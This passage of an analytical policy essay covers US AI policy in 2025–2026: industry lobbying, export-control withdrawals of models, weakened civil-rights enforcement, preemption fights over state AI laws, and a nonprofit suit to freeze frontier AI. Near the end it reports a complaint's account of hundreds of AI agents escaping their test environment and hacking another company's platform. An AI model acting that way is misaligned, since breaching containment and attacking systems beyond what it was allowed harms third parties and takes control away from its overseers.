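The definition of a mechanism is also loose. A company that breaks copyright law has not thereby changed the law or won over a regulator. And "government adopting industry framing" covers an official who repeats that regulation stifles innovation, whether the official learned this from a lobbyist or already believed it. The trained readers often disagreed at first, choosing exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues say they don't measure how much capture occurs or how it affects regulation, though they still urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency. The list is useful for knowing where to look, but it can't settle whether a particular policy would have been different without the companies.

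### What companies asked for in 2025

The White House consultation on its AI action plan allows a more direct test, because several companies published their requests. The consultation drew more than 10,000 comments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent theirs in March 2025, four months before the plan came out, and their requests differed on some important points.

| Request | Who made it | What the plan contained |
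|---|---|---|
| Faster permits and more electricity for data centres | All three | Yes, at length |
| More use of AI by government | All three | Yes |
| Federal testing of powerful models for security risks | Chiefly Anthropic | Yes, in partnership with developers |
| Federal law overriding state AI laws | OpenAI and Google | No; pressure through federal funding and a review by the communications regulator |
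| Freedom to train on copyrighted material | OpenAI and Google | Nothing |
| Tighter limits on chip exports | Anthropic; Google wanted lighter rules for cloud companies | Stricter enforcement |

AI companies got much of what they wanted from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, but they didn't dictate it. They got their way where other powerful interests had little to lose. On copyright they faced publishers, record labels and film studios, and the plan left the subject out, although Trump took the developers' side in his speech at the launch. State AI laws had defenders in both parties, and the Senate had just refused to suspend them.

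OpenAI and Google got closer to what they wanted in December 2025, when Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Michael Beckel of Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, told Raw Story that the order was "basically delivering to the AI industry what it wants". His description of the result is fair, but it doesn't prove that industry money caused it.

### When the government turned on Anthropic

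On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict sending sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes these events. A June executive order had called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

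The government forced a leading AI company to take its best products off the market for nearly three weeks. This is the clearest evidence against a crude version of the critics' case, in which the government simply does what AI companies want. It also counts against the idea that the administration opposes all AI regulation on principle, since forcing a company to withdraw a product is one of the heaviest forms of regulation.

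A subtler version of the argument remains plausible, in which one part of an industry captures the government and uses it against another. Anthropic was funding the opponents of Leading the Future. But OpenAI's president was among Leading the Future's largest donors, and OpenAI also had to hold back a model, though it was treated less harshly. These events do not prove that the government was retaliating for political reasons.

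The secrecy is a better reason to worry. In early November the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). If officials can stop a release under rules nobody outside can read, companies have more reason to stay on good terms with them, and small developers can't afford the same access. A policy that hurts the companies in June may therefore make lobbying more valuable by December. The action also didn't protect anyone from a biased hiring tool or a faulty benefits decision, so AI Now can reply that the government is able to restrain AI companies but has chosen not to when civil rights are at stake.

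### China, conviction and a divided industry

Fear of China may be enough to explain the support for data centres, the exports to allies and the control over the most capable models, but chip sales to China are harder to explain this way. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 AI chip to China, then reversed the decision in July, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, lists the reversal among the industry's rewards and reports that Nvidia's lobbying budget rose to $4.9 million that year, seven times its size in 2024.

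Officials argued that selling the chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That is a possible strategy, but the same government had considered the sales dangerous three months earlier, and Nvidia's campaign explains the change more neatly than any new fact about China. This is probably the best case for corporate influence in the period. Even so, Nvidia's lobbying money may have mattered less than its chief executive's meeting. The company still spent far less on lobbying than Amazon or Google did, and the head of a company that makes chips everybody needs would get an appointment without that spending.

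Ideology is harder to separate from money. Many of Trump's officials had opposed regulation for years. Donors can pay to elect people who already agree with them, or, like Sacks, go from investing in technology companies to advising the president. Conviction and money would then both be causes. But a president with the same beliefs and less wealthy friends might well have adopted most of the action plan anyway.

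Another problem is that divisions within the industry make it hard to infer influence from policy outcomes. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in Illinois in 2026. OpenAI's would have shielded developers of advanced models from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or did over $1 billion of damage. Anthropic preferred one that would make developers publish safety plans and report incidents. When companies disagree like this, critics can point to a company that got what it wanted after almost any decision.

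The policies the companies agree on are a better test of their influence. All the large developers want more electricity and quicker permits, and they got both in the 2025 plan and again in the permitting law of December 2026. Ballot measures a month before the law suggest that the public did not share these goals. But unions and energy companies also supported the law, so it is hard to say how much the AI companies' money contributed.

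## Have civil rights and consumer protection been sidelined?

Corporate influence on AI policy would matter less if the people AI systems hurt could rely on the law. The critics say federal agencies have stopped enforcing much of it, and that the federal government is trying to stop the states from making up for the lost enforcement.

### The harms at issue

Automated systems now help decide who gets a loan, a flat or a job interview, often with no person checking the result. In *From Principles to Policy*, Public Citizen's testimony to a House committee, Branch (2025) argued that people have little recourse because they cannot inspect or appeal these decisions. Branch's evidence included a University of Washington study in which language models ranking résumés favoured names associated with white people 85% of the time. It also included a Lehigh University study of mortgage decisions, in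 which Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants for the same chance of approval.

Both studies tested general-purpose models in experiments, not the software that employers and lenders use. The Lehigh researchers also found that telling the model to ignore race removed almost all of the bias. A lender could add that instruction, but a rejected borrower can't tell whether her lender did.

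One real case came to light because an applicant was suspicious. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, the tutoring company iTutorGroup had set its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. After an immediate rejection, the applicant applied again with a later date of birth and was offered an interview. The company paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle. Few people would think to reapply with a different date of birth, which supports the critics. But the software was a crude age filter, and a 1967 age discrimination law was enough to deal with it.

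EPIC has focused on privacy and public services. Its 2023 report *Generating Harms* covers topics including the collection of personal data to train generative AI and the use of that AI for harassment and impersonation. In a 2024 complaint to the FTC, EPIC objected to a Thomson Reuters tool that states use to look for benefit fraud. California had stopped payment on 1.1 million unemployment claims, about 600,000 of which turned out to be legitimate. Such an error can leave someone without rent money for weeks, even if the state later corrects it.

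The complaints about chatbots are newer and mostly untested in court. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that children have become addicted to a tool that "feigns human compassion to collect their data", according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others.

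### What happened to federal enforcement?

Critics complained of neglect before the second Trump administration. In May 2024, a group of senators led by Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, published a roadmap based on the Senate's 2023 AI forums. The senators recommended spending $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence, but left regulation mostly to committees. AI Now and its allies responded with a "shadow report" arguing that Congress had heard enough from executives and should write enforceable rules on discrimination, privacy, labour and competition.

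Federal agencies were at least using the laws they had. In December 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Public Citizen says this sort of enforcement has since collapsed. In August 2025 it found that the Trump administration had dropped or halted 47 of the 142 federal investigations and cases against technology companies that were open when Trump returned to office.

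Many of those 47 involved cryptocurrency companies, so the count is better evidence of leniency towards crypto than towards AI. The administration also continued some large cases against Big Tech. The FTC took Meta to trial over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion over the way it signed people up for Prime.

Two less noticed decisions are better evidence for the critics. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a neutral-looking practice can be discriminatory if it harms one group more without good reason. Hiring software seldom contains an explicit rule like iTutorGroup's, so most cases against it would need this doctrine. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, as part of the review of past orders requested in the AI Action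 Plan.

Branch also criticizes the government's own AI purchases. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic tirades in July 2025 and called itself "Mecha Hitler". In September the government agreed to offer it to federal agencies for 42 cents per agency. Branch argues persuasively that buying such a product signals to the market that federal safety principles are optional.

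But enforcement hasn't stopped altogether. In late September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, and in October it reportedly demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists these reports. The neglect is therefore clearer for civil rights than for consumer protection.

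### Three attempts at preemption, and a compromise

State AI laws cover areas including deepfakes, automated hiring, facial recognition and child safety. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99–1 against it on 1 July.

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, but failed after objections from both parties. Branch testified on 10 December, after a draft executive order against state AI laws had leaked, and described the three efforts as a single Republican strategy on behalf of the industry. Trump signed the order the next day. It told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from any money in a federal broadband programme that was not needed for building networks.

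Branch cited a Gallup poll in which 97% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and security. The poll is a good argument for having rules, but people who want them may not care whether Congress or their state writes them. Branch's better point was that the moratorium would have suspended state laws without replacing them.

That objection doesn't apply to the draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the bill would, for three years, override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.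 Trahan's office said the bill would displace a California law that makes developers summarise their training data, and would "federalize" the safety laws for advanced models in California, New York and Illinois.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that the bill turned a floor for state legislation into a ceiling while the technology was changing fast. A three-year limit partly addresses this concern, but it would be less reassuring if Congress routinely renewed the preemption.

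Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan announced a rewrite with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does. The full text had still not been published ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats take over the House in January, so the bill most likely to pass there may leave the industry without the single standard it wanted.

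### Can a president or an agency override state law?

EPIC has opposed each of the administration's moves on the ground that only Congress can preempt state law. Four days after Trump signed the order, EPIC's executive director, Alan Butler, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers the exchange.

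EPIC is right about the president, whose orders direct federal agencies and not state legislatures. Its claim about agencies is too broad, because a binding regulation can displace state law if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it. An FTC policy statement, however, only gives the agency's view and isn't binding, so a court may disagree with it.

The administration can still block or weaken state AI laws without the power to preempt them. It can persuade a judge that a state law burdens interstate commerce, or a state can back down before a court rules. In Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have sped up the legislature, but Polis had doubted the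 original law since he signed it, and Colorado had already postponed it once.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, argues for preemption on practical grounds. It counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and says companies need one national rulebook. When Connecticut's legislature passed a broad AI bill in 2026, CCIA asked the governor to veto it, saying it could create "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

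CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reported that some $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption, which is the point in dispute.

The argument has some force without the number. A small company that sells hiring software in 20 states may need a lawyer for each one. But many of the 131 laws don't apply to such a company, and the FRONTIER Act wouldn't help it much, since it covers only developers of the largest models. A single federal law on hiring software would help, but so far the industry has put more effort into removing state rules than into proposing strong federal ones.

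### A job applicant in Illinois

Suppose an automated screening tool rejects a woman's job application. Colorado's 2024 act would have required the company to tell her the main reasons and let her appeal, to a human where feasible, but Colorado replaced the act before it took effect.

Illinois is a better place to test the federal proposals. An amendment to its Human Rights Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids employers to use AI in recruitment or hiring if the effect is to discriminate by race, sex, age or another protected characteristic. Employers must also give notice that they use AI for these purposes. The notice clause mentions only "an employee", but it would make little sense in hiring unless it also covered applicants. An applicant can file a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights and may later go to court.

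| Federal proposal | Would she keep these rights? |
|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, as the House passed it in 2025 | In part. Illinois could not have enforced the notice rule, which applies only to AI. Its general ban on job discrimination would probably have survived. |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Yes, unless the Justice Department wins in court or Illinois gives in to keep its broadband money. |
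| White House framework, March 2026 | Yes for now. The framework only recommends that Congress pass a "minimally burdensome" national standard. |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Yes. The draft covers laws on developing AI, and Illinois regulates how an employer uses it. |
| FTC policy statement, proposed July 2026 | Yes, although an employer could cite it in court against the discrimination rule. |
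| FRONTIER Act, including the November rewrite | Yes. The bill spares state rules for companies that deploy AI. |

So the moratorium was much more dangerous to her than anything Congress was considering by late 2026. But the line between development and use could still cause trouble. If Illinois also required the software's developer to test it for bias before selling it, the developer could argue under the June draft that this was a rule about development.

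The rejected applicant's larger problem is that Illinois law gives her little protection. The employer doesn't have to explain the rejection or have anyone review it. To prove discrimination, she would need to know how the tool treated other applicants, but the employer or its supplier holds those records. If the software simply misread her CV, she has no claim.

Private plaintiffs can also sue over disparate impact under federal law, even if federal agencies won't, and none of these proposals would change that. In May 2025 a federal judge let an age discrimination claim against Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, go ahead on behalf of applicants across the country.

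### The suit to stop more capable AI

Public Citizen has also turned to California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices but has no provisions on AI. On 12 November 2026 the group and three other nonprofits, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under that law in San Francisco. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

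Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which has little to do with biased hiring, opens with a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped their test environment and hacked another company's platform. It then cites the executives' own warnings, which AI Now tends to regard as advertising. Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%, and the company told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

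The plaintiffs argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or to people's use of their property. They call several practices unlawful, including building AI that improves itself and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. They want a court order rather than damages. The order would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on the day of filing, and would stop AI from directing research into more capable AI, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

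To be entitled to sue under this law, private plaintiffs like the nonprofits must first show that they lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, Associated Press, 2026). That may be enough, since California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. The state's attorney general, who doesn't need to show such a loss, has brought a separate case against OpenAI under the same law over the July attack.

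Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of safety problems increasingly persuasive but the case for the injunction the nonprofits want "considerably more difficult". He points out that nobody can fully predict how aircraft or medicines will behave either, and that governments allow them because people can manage the risks. A judge would also have to decide what "more capable" means for a model that is better at mathematics and worse at hacking. An order against five companies would leave every other developer free to continue, including those in China. Many judges would also say that such a large decision belongs to a legislature.

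Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. By 13 November none of them had filed an answer in court, and Bot Mutiny had found no ruling. Florida had made a milder request in September, asking a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was also still pending in mid-November.
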